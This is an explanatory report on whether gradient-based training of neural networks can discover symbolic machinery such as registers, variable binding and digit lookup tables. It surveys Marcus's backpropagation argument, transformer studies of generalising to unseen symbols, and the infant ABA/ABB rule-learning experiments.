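# Can gradient-based training discover symbolic algorithms, or must their parts be built in?

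## What registers, lookup tables and gradient descent are

An artificial neural network learns from example questions paired with their answers. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs are close to the right answers. For an ordinary computer program, a person writes an algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure, and the machine carries it out using parts that engineers designed for the purpose, such as registers that hold values, memories with addresses, and tables of stored answers. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science have disagreed about whether training can produce such parts, or something that serves the same function, in a network that started without them. Nativists think this is unlikely. They hold that the machinery for manipulating symbols is probably innate in people and that engineers must design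 it into machines. Connectionists think a general network can learn it.

Both sides accept that networks learn a great deal. They disagree about what training produces in the hard case, called input-output training, where the network is given only questions and final answers, without the steps between them.

### Weights, error and one step of training

A network consists of units and the connections between them. Each unit has an activity and each connection has a weight, both of which are numbers. A unit multiplies each activity it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function, often an S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1. The input units represent the question, and the output units represent the answer. Hidden units between them recode the input into a form the output units can use.

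Training usually starts from random weights. After each example or batch of examples, backpropagation computes how much every weight contributed to the error, the gap between the network's output and the target. Gradient descent then changes each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a leading nativist, explains the name by comparing training to walking downhill in search of the lowest point in a landscape, where the height of the ground is the error.

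Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, gave the rule for the size of each step:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

The learning rate is a small constant. For an output unit with the S-shaped logistic function, the error signal is (t − o) × o × (1 − o), where o is the unit's activity and t its target. A hidden unit has no target, so backpropagation computes its error signal from those of the units it feeds. It multiplies each of those signals by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and multiplies the total by the hidden unit's own o × (1 − o). The calculation runs backwards through the network, one layer at a time, and takes about as much computation as running the network forwards.

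Suppose a hidden unit with activity 0.5 feeds a single output unit through a weight of 0.8. The output unit receives 0.4, which the logistic curve turns into roughly 0.6. If the target is 1, the error signal is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight grows by 0.5 × 0.096 × 0.5 = 0.024. The hidden unit's error signal is about 0.019, so a connection into it from an input unit with activity 1 gains about 0.01. These changes raise the output only from 0.599 to 0.602, which is why training takes so many steps. A connection from an input unit with activity 0 does not change, and one nativist argument relies on this fact.

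Gradient descent needs activation functions with a usable slope, which an on-off switch lacks. Rumelhart and colleagues observe that a switch's derivative is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else. The logistic curve has a usable slope but never quite reaches 0 or 1 while the weights are finite, so they set the targets for tasks with yes-or-no answers at 0.1 and 0.9. A network of logistic units can therefore only approximate a computer's registers, which are banks of switches.

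### Networks that read sequences

The simplest networks take in their whole input at once. Text and long sums are represented as sequences of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or digits. Two designs for handling sequences recur throughout the debate.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time. At each step, its hidden units receive the new token and their own activities from the previous step. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can retain information about earlier tokens only in those activities. Researchers often train such networks to predict the next word of a sentence, using the word that actually comes next as the target.

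The transformer, the design behind current large language models, keeps a separate vector, or list of numbers, for every position in the sequence. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Layers contain an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. Each position produces a query, compares it with a key at every position it can access, and takes in a weighted average of their contents, with better matches weighted more heavily. The feed-forward part is a small network that works on each position separately. To generate text, a transformer produces one token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text, so it can use its own output to store intermediate results. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan,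 2022) suggests on these grounds that a transformer might act as the processor of a larger symbolic system whose memory is the text outside it.

### Adding two ten-digit numbers

One way to find 6,047,381,925 + 2,518,640,397 is to look it up in a list of every sum of two numbers with up to ten digits. Each number can take 10^10 values, so the list needs 10^20 entries, and a machine that wrote a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to finish. The list would not cover eleven-digit numbers, which would need another list a hundred times as long.

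Schoolchildren use a much smaller table. It has 200 entries, one for each combination of a first digit, a second digit and a carry of 0 or 1 (10 × 10 × 2), and each entry gives the digit to write and the new carry. The work begins in the rightmost column:

| Column, from the right | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
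| 3 | 9 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Six more columns complete the answer, 8,566,022,322. A record of intermediate steps like this one is called an execution trace. Some experimenters train networks on such traces. In input-output training, the network receives only the two numbers and their sum.

The procedure needs a register for the carry, which is a store that holds one value at a time and that the procedure can read, write and overwrite whatever the value is. One bit is enough for the carry. The digits of the two numbers are in an addressable memory, a set of stores that the procedure reaches by addresses or keys it can produce itself. Here the address is the column number, so the procedure moves to the next column by adding one. *The Coding Question* (Gallistel, 2017) contrasts this with content-addressable memory. An address gives an item's location but no information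 about its content, whereas in a content-addressable memory the probe must include part of the stored content to retrieve the rest. Computers nearly always use addresses. According to Gallistel, neural network models of the brain have no memory that the computation can read and write, and none that it can address.

Variable binding is the temporary linking of a variable to a particular value, as when x is set to 7. At column 3, the variables "first digit", "second digit" and "carry" have the values 9, 3 and 1, and one column later they have the values 1, 0 and 1. The instruction that the adder repeats (look up the two digits and the carry, write the result, store the new carry, move left) does not refer to any particular digit. It is an operation over variables, a rule that applies in the same way to every value they can take, so the method works for numbers of any length, including numbers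 nobody has added before.

Real machines have worked this way. The IBM 1620 computer added numbers by looking up digits in a table stored at memory positions 00300 to 00399 (IBM, 1965). To add 185 and 52, the machine put the units digits, 5 and 2, after the fixed prefix 003 to get the address 00352, which held a 7. The tens digits, 8 and 5, gave address 00385, which held a 3 with a flag marking a carry. In the hundreds column, the machine used 0 for the missing digit of 52. The carry raised that 0 to 1, so the machine looked up address 00311 and found 2, which completed the answer, 237. The table needed only 100 entries because the machine added the carry into the next address instead of keeping separate entries for it. The table was separate from the procedure, and a programmer could damage the table while leaving the procedure intact. On the manual's page *Data Flow and Field Length Definition*,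 IBM told users not to alter the table because wrong entries could produce wrong arithmetic.

"Lookup table" therefore has two senses, which are easily confused in arguments about neural networks. The list of 10^20 sums is a store of memorised answers, which is what critics usually mean when they dismiss a network as a mere lookup table. The 200-entry digit table is a component of an algorithm, and a researcher who found one inside a trained network, along with a carry register, would have good evidence that training had discovered the school method. Marcus argues in *Relations between Variables*, another chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, that consulting a table does not by itself amount to applying a rule. A table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve and 3 with Cain contains nothing that extends to a new case. In column addition, the general part is the procedure that uses the table.

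### Representing, learning and being symbolic

A network can represent an algorithm if some setting of its weights computes it. The standard small example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network whose inputs connect only to the output cannot compute it, but adding one unit between them, called a hidden unit, is enough. In a network that Rumelhart and colleagues describe, the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2, which cancels the two inputs. These weights are hand-written, meaning that a person chose them instead of training the network. Engineers build adding circuits from logical operations of this kind, so a large enough network with hand-written weights can add ten-digit numbers.

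Neural networks can also implement registers. Marcus reports in *Relations between Variables* that a single unit that feeds back into itself can store one bit if the feedback has the right weight. An input of 1 sets the unit to 1, an input of 0 sets it to 0, and an input of 0.5 leaves it roughly unchanged. In the opening chapter, *Cognitive Architecture*, he grants that all multilayer perceptrons, the layered networks described above, can in principle represent abstract relationships between variables, but adds that only some do.

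This report calls an algorithm learnable if training reliably reaches a setting of the weights that computes it. Gradient descent can stop in a local minimum, where every small step makes the error worse, or it can take impractically long. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged both dangers and answered them with simulations rather than a proof. A network may also fit its training examples perfectly with the wrong procedure, because a few thousand worked sums are consistent with the school method of addition, with a partial list of memorised answers and with many procedures in between. Whatever makes a learner prefer one of these solutions to another is its inductive bias. Later experiments on addition in transformers test the gap between what a network can compute and what training finds.

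Whether a successful network counts as symbolic depends largely on the definition. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues found that researchers use the word for at least seven different properties, from human readability to the ability to generalise, and kept two as the most relevant. The first is an architecture in which a processor reads from and writes to a separate memory. The second is the use of abstract rules, meaning rules that do not refer to specific inputs. "Map any input to itself" is abstract, while "map a to a and b to b" is not, even for a system that will only ever receive a and b. They also point out that a network's success at a task described by a rule does not show that it has internalised the rule, unless one can show that it would have failed otherwise. This demanding standard applies equally to people who cite a network's failures as proof that it has no rules.

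Neither criterion requires that a person put the symbols there. Marcus (2022), in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, makes the same distinction between how a system arises and how it operates once it has developed. In his view, a network that learned to manipulate symbols would still be a hybrid of network and symbols, so proof that training can build registers would be evidence against innateness and for symbols.

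### Three kinds of system

In the same essay, Marcus sorts possible systems into three kinds. Some have all the machinery for manipulating symbols from the start, as virtually all programming languages do. Others start without it but can learn it, given the right data and training environment. The rest cannot learn all of it even with adequate training. He places the deep learning systems of 2022 in this last group, with some caveats, because they started with no symbolic machinery and, in his judgement, acquired none that was reliable.

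Marcus was replying to *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, in which the philosopher Jacob Browning and the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun asked whether deep learning systems can learn to manipulate symbols. He read them as arguing that the ability might be learned rather than innate, and answered that "of course it could" be learned. But he thinks something must be innate, either symbol manipulation itself or some undiscovered thing that makes it possible to learn symbol manipulation. In the second case, the right design would belong to the middle group. The positions therefore differ on whether backpropagation and a general architecture are already enough, or whether today's networks still lack some ingredient.

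Testing which systems can learn symbol manipulation is hard, because a network may fail only for lack of better data, or succeed without using symbols. Marcus's own evidence included Minerva, a language model that had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers, but one model's weakness in 2022 is little evidence about its successors. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks now combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly, as people do. These abilities long supplied some of the strongest evidence that human minds are symbolic systems. If they are right, the abilities no longer reveal what kind of mechanism produces them, in a network or in a person, and the case has to rest on how networks learn and what researchers find inside them.

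## The nativist argument from how backpropagation changes weights

Backpropagation adjusts each connection in a network using only information available at that connection. Gary Marcus based his main argument against connectionism on this fact, first in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) and then in *The Algebraic Mind*. In the 1998 article, he grants that some network could represent every rule he discusses, but argues that training on a realistic set of examples would not find the weights needed to do so.

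He argued against eliminative connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can replace symbols and variables in explanations of the mind. He did not object to implementational connectionism, which tries to show how a network could manipulate symbols, and he hoped the paper would revive interest in it.

### Copying a string of digits

Suppose a learner sees four input strings, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with an identical output, and must then give the output for 1111. People Marcus asked informally said 1111. In the simulations he describes in *Relations between Variables*, a layered network trained by backpropagation generally returned 1110.

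Both answers fit the training data. The last digit of the target was 0 in all four pairs (one sentence in the book mistakenly says it was always 1), so a learner that relies on frequencies has no reason to expect a 1 there. Marcus accepts that the network's inference is mathematically sound, but he argues that people treat the four columns alike, while nothing in the network marks them as alike.

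Marcus got the same result with a larger network of ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. The network learned to copy its input when trained on all 1,024 possible strings, but when trained only on strings ending in 0, which are the even numbers, it failed on the odd numbers. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of hidden layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

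Copying suits the argument because every new input needs a new output, so remembering old answers cannot help. Marcus calls such functions universally quantified one-to-one mappings because they apply to everything in their domain and no two inputs share an output. Other examples are adding *-ed* to a verb and forming the Indonesian plural, which turns *buku* (book) into *buku-buku*. Deciding whether a number is odd or even requires no new outputs, because the learner has already produced both possible answers during training.

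### Why the needed weight never changes

The result follows from the update rule given earlier, which multiplies each weight change by the activity of the sending unit. In the simplest case, four input units connect directly to four output units. In this example, every weight starts at 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.5. When the input is 1110, each output unit receives 0.3, which the logistic curve turns into about 0.574. The target is 1 for output unit 1 and 0 for output unit 4.

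| Connection | Activity of sender | Error signal at receiver | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 1 | +0.104 | +0.052 |
| Input 1 to output 4 | 1 | −0.140 | −0.070 |
| Input 4 to output 1 | 0 | +0.104 | 0 |
| Input 4 to output 4 | 0 | −0.140 | 0 |

To copy the last digit, the network needs a strong positive weight from input 4 to output 4. That weight stays at 0.1 however long training lasts, because the learning rule multiplies each weight change by the input, and input 4 is 0 in every example. Marcus calls this input independence. The weights into output 4 from the other three inputs keep falling, since the target there is always 0. When the network is given 1111, those three weights, now negative, outweigh the 0.1, and the last digit comes out as 0.

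The other half of the argument is output independence. The error signal at output 4 depends only on that unit's own activity and target, so outputs 1, 2 and 3 can all learn to copy their columns without helping output 4 learn to copy its own. Marcus therefore describes such a network as a set of separate classifiers, one for each output unit.

Hidden units complicate this, because each one adds up error signals from all the output units it feeds, so the outputs jointly shape the hidden layer's code. In *Relations between Variables* Marcus acknowledges this link but argues that it is too weak. Whatever code the hidden layer learns, the network must still learn the connections from that layer to output 4, and it learns them only from examples whose target is 0.

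The argument is exact for inputs that stay at 0. For inputs that stay at another constant value, Marcus says the mathematics is more complex, and he relies on simulations, in which the network learned only to give the same output as before.

He generalises the result with the idea of a training space. A test item lies inside the space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise. A network can do well on items inside the space. Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network, which learned facts such as who is whose mother, was trained on 100 of 104 facts and then got three of the other four right in one run and all four in another. But each person had a separate unit, so adding a new person meant adding an untrained unit. Given the fact that Dweezil is the sibling of Moon, the network could not infer that Moon is the sibling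 of Dweezil.

### More practice, and words instead of digits

People have years of experience that these small networks lack. To make up some of the difference, Marcus first trained his ten-digit network to copy every string, so that all its units had been used. He then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers, and it failed to generalize to odd numbers.

The experiment in *Relations between Variables* is better controlled because one network switches between two rules. An extra input unit indicated whether the network should copy the four digits or invert them, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1. Marcus trained the network to invert all 16 possible strings, and then to copy, using only the strings ending in 0. The input unit for the last digit had been on in half of the inversion examples, but this experience did not carry over to copying, and the network still could not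 copy 1111.

These tests weaken the appeal to experience but do not refute it, because each network had practised only one background task. An adult who reverses a row of unfamiliar squiggles has already reversed, copied and rearranged many kinds of things. Two small simulations are not enough to settle how such varied practice would affect a network.

Marcus ran a similar test on language with a recurrent network designed by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman. The network predicted the next word of a sentence and had one input unit and one output unit for each word. Marcus gave it 40 hidden units and trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". He then presented "a blicket is a", which people tend to finish with "blicket". The network never activated the output unit for "blicket". In some runs it activated "rose" or "tulip", and in others it activated no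 word strongly. Training it first on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not help.

Another of Marcus's simulations shows that a network can give a correct answer even though its output units learn independently. He trained a network on sentences in which John and Bill each love Mary and Susan. Given "John blickets", with a verb it had never seen, the network activated both "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70, much as a person might expect either name. But the two units responded similarly only because their training histories were similar. When he trained the network further on "John blickets Susan" alone, the activation of "Susan" rose and that of "Mary" fell. A person who hears the same sentence repeatedly does not come to think that "John blickets Mary" is ungrammatical.

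### A network with one unit per variable

All these networks spread a variable over several units. The four digits together are the value of one variable, "the input", and each digit has its own unit. Elman's network uses a whole bank of units for the variable "current word". A different design gives the variable a single unit whose activity is its value, such as 7.0 or 3,252.0. One connection links this unit to a single output unit that passes on whatever it receives.

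This network copies its input if its weight is 1 and doubles it if its weight is 2. Training on a few pairs, such as 2 with 2 and 5 with 5, moves its only weight towards 1, which lets it copy 7 or 3,252 as well. Input independence isn't a problem here, because no value has its own connection that could go untrained.

However, a network with this design can compute little else. *Relations between Variables* gives the example of a telephone directory, where no single weight can turn a person's place in the alphabet into that person's number. Marcus also denies that the design helps eliminative connectionists, because he thinks the network implements symbol manipulation, with the unit as a register and the connection as a copy instruction. His argument therefore applies specifically to networks in which several units encode each variable and a local rule trains each weight separately.

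### The engineering form of the argument

A computer copies a number by copying all its bits in parallel. It copies a 1 in the last place correctly even if no earlier number had a 1 there, because an engineer gave every bit the same circuit. According to *Relations between Variables*, a neural network has essentially the same wiring diagram as a digital chip that copies if its only connections are a strong one from each input to the corresponding output.

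Nativists can generalize this argument. People designed registers, addressable memories and lookup tables because many computations need them. Training adjusts weights only to reduce the gap between outputs and targets on the examples, so a part's usefulness elsewhere does not affect training. In the four-digit example, the slope of the error with respect to the missing connection's weight is zero throughout training, so gradient descent never changes that weight, even though the connection would be useful for other computations.

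Marcus comes closest to making this argument near the end of the 1998 paper, where he writes that backpropagation detects correlations between features and "can never bootstrap its way into detecting correlations between variables", whatever the structure of the environment. In a later talk, *The atoms of neural computation*, he restates the point as a design requirement, saying that a network that extrapolates correctly will need something that corresponds to the apparatus of symbol manipulation. He lists ways to represent variables, their instances and the links between them, and operations such as adding and storing.

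The talk shares its title with a 2014 article in *Science* by Marcus, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the computer scientist Tom Dean. The article's companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014), proposes a catalogue of the brain's elementary computations, "akin to the basic instructions in a microprocessor". It contrasts this with looking for one master algorithm that derives networks by gradient descent. Neither the talk nor the companion document states that gradient descent cannot produce a register or a lookup table.

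The companion document even describes a system that poses a problem for the strong claim. In the Neural Turing Machine, Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka joined a recurrent network to a memory that it could address by location or by content, and trained the whole system by gradient descent. Marcus and colleagues write that the networks seemed to learn sequential algorithms requiring variable binding and indirection (using one stored value to find another). The designers had supplied the memory, so the result shows that training can teach a network to use such a part, but not that training can invent one.

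The zero slope also depends on a gap in the data. When the examples exercise every column, every relevant weight receives a signal, and Marcus's ten-digit network learned to copy when it saw all 1,024 strings. His derivation therefore proves that training gives no guidance towards the right circuit for the columns it leaves out. It would take a further argument, about which solutions gradient descent reaches most easily, to show that training gives no guidance towards registers or tables even when the data are rich. The update rule alone does not establish this.

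### Registers, treelets and genes

Marcus's alternative begins with registers. In *Relations between Variables* he suggests that they are as central to human thought as to computers, partly because people can remember something that happened only once. In an example he takes from Ray Jackendoff and Maja Mataric, a driver who always parks in lot L parks one morning in lot E. That evening the driver thinks of L out of habit, but after a moment remembers parking in E. Gradual changes to connection weights explain the habit better than they explain the memory of that one morning. Marcus proposes that a brain cell that feeds back into itself might serve as a register, or that a cell might store a value internally by changing which genes are active.

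A register holds a single value, which is not enough to represent the structure of a sentence. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog", for example, contain the same words in different roles. To represent such structure, Marcus proposed the treelet, a small hierarchy of registers with places for the parts of a larger unit. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026), which offers its own implementation, describes the treelet as a scaffold that leaves open which basic operations its registers support. It also reports that Marcus was explicit that his proposal was plausible but speculative.

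Marcus thought genes could build this machinery before any learning takes place. The blog post *Gary Marcus and Our Innate Linguistic Capacity* (2022) quotes passages from *The Algebraic Mind* in which he proposes that some genes switch on others in cascades and, together with the activity of the cells, build the circuits "without in any way depending on learning". He rejects the idea that DNA contains a wiring diagram listing every connection. Marcus and colleagues later suggested a more detailed mechanism, in which cells carrying a particular molecular tag could find cells with a matching cue and connect to them. Two areas of cortex might then look alike under a microscope but be wired for different computations.

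The evidence for this is only suggestive. In his talk, Marcus cites a brain-imaging study by Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene, in which people read sentences made from five verbs and four nouns. Activity in one region indicated who performed the action, and activity in a neighbouring region indicated who underwent it, even for a verb the researchers had left out when fitting their analysis. The regions behave somewhat like registers for "agent" and "patient". But scans of adult brains cannot show whether the regions came to work this way through genes or experience.

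Experiments on rerouted senses appear to count against the proposal. Mriganka Sur and his collaborators redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of animals, and that cortex processed them, which suggests that one kind of tissue could learn either job. Marcus and colleagues reply that the rerouted cortex kept some of its original properties, that the resulting vision had defects, and that nobody had reported the same success with an area as different as the prefrontal cortex. Their reply leaves their proposal possible but does not directly support it.

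Marcus has also withdrawn his original claim that the ability to represent arbitrary trees is among the components of the mind. In the talk, he says this was probably wrong, because people lose track of deeply nested sentences and remember the gist of a sentence better than its form. He now thinks the brain links small tree fragments, only a few at a time. He stands by the other components, especially operations over variables.

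### "Unlikely" and "never"

When Marcus writes "never" in the 1998 paper, he is referring to backpropagation in the networks of the time. He is more cautious about whether some other algorithm might detect relations between variables. He says that his results do not rule this out, but adds that nobody has shown how to build such an algorithm without presupposing variables.

Marcus is milder still about learning in general. In his 2022 essay, he says that the book called the learning of symbol manipulation unlikely but "hardly" impossible. He quotes its conclusion that the evidence, which included experiments on infants, was consistent with innateness but did not guarantee it. The essay restates the argument from training just as cautiously, saying that three-layer forerunners of today's networks failed to acquire parts of symbol manipulation, so there was no guarantee that any system could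 learn it. This inference is fair but weak, because it leaves the question to experiments on other networks.

### Elman's reply

In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus reports that Elman answered in 1998 by showing that his sentence-prediction network could generalise within its training space on a function that was not one-to-one. Marcus replied that this missed the point, because his claim was about one-to-one functions outside the training space.

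Elman also said that representing each word by its own unit, which the derivation depends on, was useful but not necessary. If each word is a pattern over many shared units, a new word may consist entirely of units that training has already adjusted, so no weight has to stay frozen. Marcus objected that shared units help only when the new item has no new feature, and that some new item might always have one. He also argued that shared units create a problem at the output that the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg had named the superposition catastrophe.

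A network that predicts the next word has to represent many possibilities at once, and if words share units, different sets of possibilities can produce the same output. Suppose a is coded as 1010, b as 1100, c as 0011 and d as 0101. Predicting "a or d" switches on all four units, and so does predicting "b or c". In an unpublished 1988 report, Elman tried random ten-digit codes for words, and the network still made many mistakes after five passes through 10,000 sentences.

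Marcus's answer succeeds against a network that uses shared units for both input and output. Today's language models instead represent each token internally as a dense vector over shared units and give it a separate score at the output, so "a or d" and "b or c" stay distinct. They also split an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into fragments that occurred in training, which largely meets the objection about new features. Elman's reply was therefore partly right. However, the separate output scores bring back a form of output independence, and later experiments on transformers found problems with it.

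### Networks that reuse the same weights

The premise that each weight learns separately fails when a network uses the same set of weights at every position. Before the 1998 paper appeared, critics gave Marcus an example in which one input unit is connected to one output unit, and the pair moves along the string, processing one digit at a time.

Training this network on 1110 adds up the changes from all four positions. The first three push the shared weight towards copying a 1. The fourth adds no change to that weight because its input is 0, but it uses the same weight, so the changes from the other three apply to it too. After training on the four pairs, which contain many examples of 1 going to 1 and of 0 going to 0, the network will turn 1111 into 1111.

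Marcus agrees that the sliding network extends copying to any string, but objects that it carries out a symbolic program, "copy each bit until the string is empty", and that the device that moves the window performs most of the task. Whether shared weights amount to built-in structure is a separate dispute. He limited his proof about what backpropagation can learn to models in which every weight trains independently, so it does not cover networks with shared weights.

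Transformers share weights across positions, so his derivation, which guarantees failure, does not apply to their columns. They could still fail, because a transformer also receives each token's position and could learn that the fourth digit is always 0, a rule that fits the four training pairs perfectly.

Even when a network shares weights across positions, each word can still have its own weights. Elman's network used the same weights at every step of a sentence, yet it failed on "blicket" because that word had its own untrained units. A transformer likewise has two vectors of weights specific to each token. The embedding represents the token in the input, and the unembedding determines the token's score in the output. The modern test of Marcus's argument is therefore whether a model can handle a symbol that never occurred in training.

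### Symbols a network has never seen

*Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) took up his challenge for the relation of equality. Its networks had no symbolic operators and received each item as a random or pretrained vector. They learned to tell whether two items were the same. A model trained on that task could then perform a harder one, comparing one pair of items with another, without further training.

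A random vector activates many units at once, so a new item does not depend on a unit that was always 0 in training, and the problem of input independence largely disappears. However, the network already gave the answers "same" and "different" in training, so the experiments address the part of Marcus's argument about inputs but not the part about outputs.

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, separated the two halves mathematically. They studied template tasks, in which a pattern contains placeholders that any symbol can fill. For example, the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. A network trained on AA, BB, AB and BA must then label CC and CD correctly.

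They proved that fully connected networks, the kind Marcus discussed, fail at this no matter how much data they are trained on, and they say the proof supports his criticism. In their analysis each symbol has its own input, and such a network treats two strings as similar only if they have the same symbol in the same place. By that measure AA has nothing in common with either BB or BC, so training on AA gives the network no basis for treating BB and BC differently. The random vectors in the 2020 experiments avoid this problem because different symbols share units, which probably explains why those networks succeeded.

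Attention works on a different comparison. It matches the positions of a string against one another, and this pattern of matches is the same for AA and BB and different for BC, whatever the letters are. Using this, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn any task in this family and apply it to unseen symbols. With high probability, they showed, the error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

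where n is the number of examples, C is a constant for the task, δ sets the allowed chance of a larger error, and ρ measures the variety of symbols. If 100 symbols are equally likely to fill a single placeholder, ρ is 100. The second term does not shrink as n grows, so the guarantee requires more varied symbols as well as more examples. The proof concerns a very wide transformer with one layer, and only its final weights are trained. Experiments on ordinary transformers agreed with it, though even simple tasks needed a surprising amount of data.

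The result reverses when the answer is itself a symbol. The simplest such task is copying, where a model is trained to answer A with A, B with B and C with C, then tested on D. The team proved that a transformer with large embeddings does not begin to improve on D as it learns the others. In a space with many dimensions, the vectors for different symbols are almost at right angles, so training on A, B and C changes how the network treats their directions but has little effect on D's. This is the same problem as Marcus's frozen weight, except that training misses a direction instead of a unit stuck at 0. The proof covers only early training, but copying also got worse in the team's experiments as the embeddings grew.

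Adding one trainable number per attention head was enough to repair it. The head normally passes what it reads through a table of trained weights. The researchers added a path that skips this table and only multiplies the token's vector by a trainable number b. Because b is the same for every symbol, training on A, B and C also adjusts it for D, as happened with the single weight in the network with one unit per variable.

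People designed that path, which supports the nativist's argument. But the same paper contains a hint that training can produce something similar. In GPT-2, a language model trained in the ordinary way on text, the researchers found attention heads whose weights had a strong diagonal, the same pattern that they had built by hand into their additions. The trained GPT-2 also learned a template task better than a GPT-2 with random weights. The researchers suggest that the diagonals might be responsible, but they did not test this by removing the diagonals.

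Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) later found in *To See the Unseen* that the repair fails when a problem contains more than one new symbol. They trained ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?", and held back 100 tokens to use as new names in the test. The output weights of these unseen tokens had collapsed to nearly the same vector. A model can then hardly distinguish two unseen tokens, U1 and U2, so it cannot follow "If U1 then U2", even with a path for copying.

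The cause lies in how the output weights learn. A token that is never the right answer never receives a push towards any context. It receives a small push away from contexts in which the model gives it some probability, and it shrinks through weight decay, a standard setting that pulls all weights towards zero. Two unseen tokens undergo nearly the same changes, so the initial difference between them fades. Lazić and colleagues proved that under ordinary gradient descent each step multiplies the distance between them by at most

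1 − λη + ηr²p

where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay, r a limit on the size of the vectors entering the last layer, and p the highest probability that the model gives either token on the training data. Once the model fits the data, p is close to zero. If λη is 0.001, the distance then halves about every 700 steps. The experiments used a more elaborate optimiser that the proof does not cover, and the unseen tokens bunched together there too, even without weight decay.

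To fix this, the researchers added separate attention heads for copying, trained on a wide variety of symbols, and either froze the embeddings or reset them periodically so that they could not collapse. With these changes, the transformers handled new names reliably. But the training data included the full chain of deductions for each problem, so the models were shown the algorithm. Their success shows that a trained network can apply a procedure to any symbol, but leaves open whether it could have found the procedure from questions and answers alone.

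The collapse also occurs in released models. Google's Gemma 3 models reserve 99 tokens that their training never used, so that developers can later give them meanings. Lazić and colleagues found that the vectors for these tokens had become closely correlated and were a poor starting point for further training.

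## The nativist argument from infants, animals and evolution

The update rule explains why some networks fail to extend a rule to new symbols, but it does not show that people or animals are born with machinery that avoids this failure. Nativists look for that evidence in biology, and their best-known example is an experiment on seven-month-old infants.

### Two minutes of syllables

In 1999, Marcus and three co-workers reported in *Science* that infants could learn a simple abstract rule. Sixteen infants listened for two minutes to synthesised three-syllable sentences. Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". All then heard sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while a light flashed beside the loudspeaker. Fifteen of the 16 looked towards the light for longer when the sentence broke the pattern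 they had heard. The average looking time was 9.0 seconds for sentences that broke the pattern and 6.3 seconds for those that followed it.

The infants might have picked up a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants instead of a repeated syllable. A second experiment used syllables that ruled this out, and 15 of 16 infants again looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern (7.35 seconds against 5.6). A third experiment compared AAB with ABB, so noticing an immediate repetition would not be enough to tell them apart. All 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern (8.5 seconds against 6.4).

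Every test syllable was new, so statistics about which syllable tends to follow which could not have helped the infants. Marcus and his co-workers concluded that the infants had learned a relation between variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They also trained Elman's recurrent network on the sentences, but it could not tell the two patterns apart in new syllables because it learns each word's weights separately. In *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, Alhama and Zuidema (2019) describe the mechanism Marcus proposed as three registers, one for each position in the sentence, and a rule that compares their contents. They point out that this mechanism specifies what the infants learn but not how the infants find the rule.

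The connectionists McClelland and Plaut replied in the same year that the findings did not help decide whether infants learn abstract rules. They described several ways statistical learning might produce the same looking times.

### What the rival networks needed

Other connectionists built networks that reproduced the result. Alhama and Zuidema's review shows that each one depended on something that Elman's network lacked.

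Michiro Negishi changed the input code so that real numbers represented each syllable's vowel height and place of articulation. New syllables therefore used units that training had already adjusted. Marcus answered that a unit which can take any value is already a register. Alhama and Zuidema doubt this, because the network's hidden layer distorts the values rather than simply copying them. Thomas Shultz also used numerical codes, with a single number for each syllable, but other researchers later found that his network failed with different phonemes and with numbers outside its training range.

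Mark Seidenberg and Elman gave their network prior experience. They first trained it on 120 syllables to signal whether each one matched the one before, and then trained it with feedback on both ABA and ABB sentences. For new sentences, its output was below 0.01 for ABA and between 0.62 and 0.85 for ABB. The infants, however, had heard only one pattern and received no feedback. Marcus added that the training signal followed a symbolic rule, "if X equals Y then 1, else 0". Seidenberg and Elman replied that the signal came from outside the network and did not make the network symbolic. Their reply is sound, but it does not explain where an infant would get such a signal.

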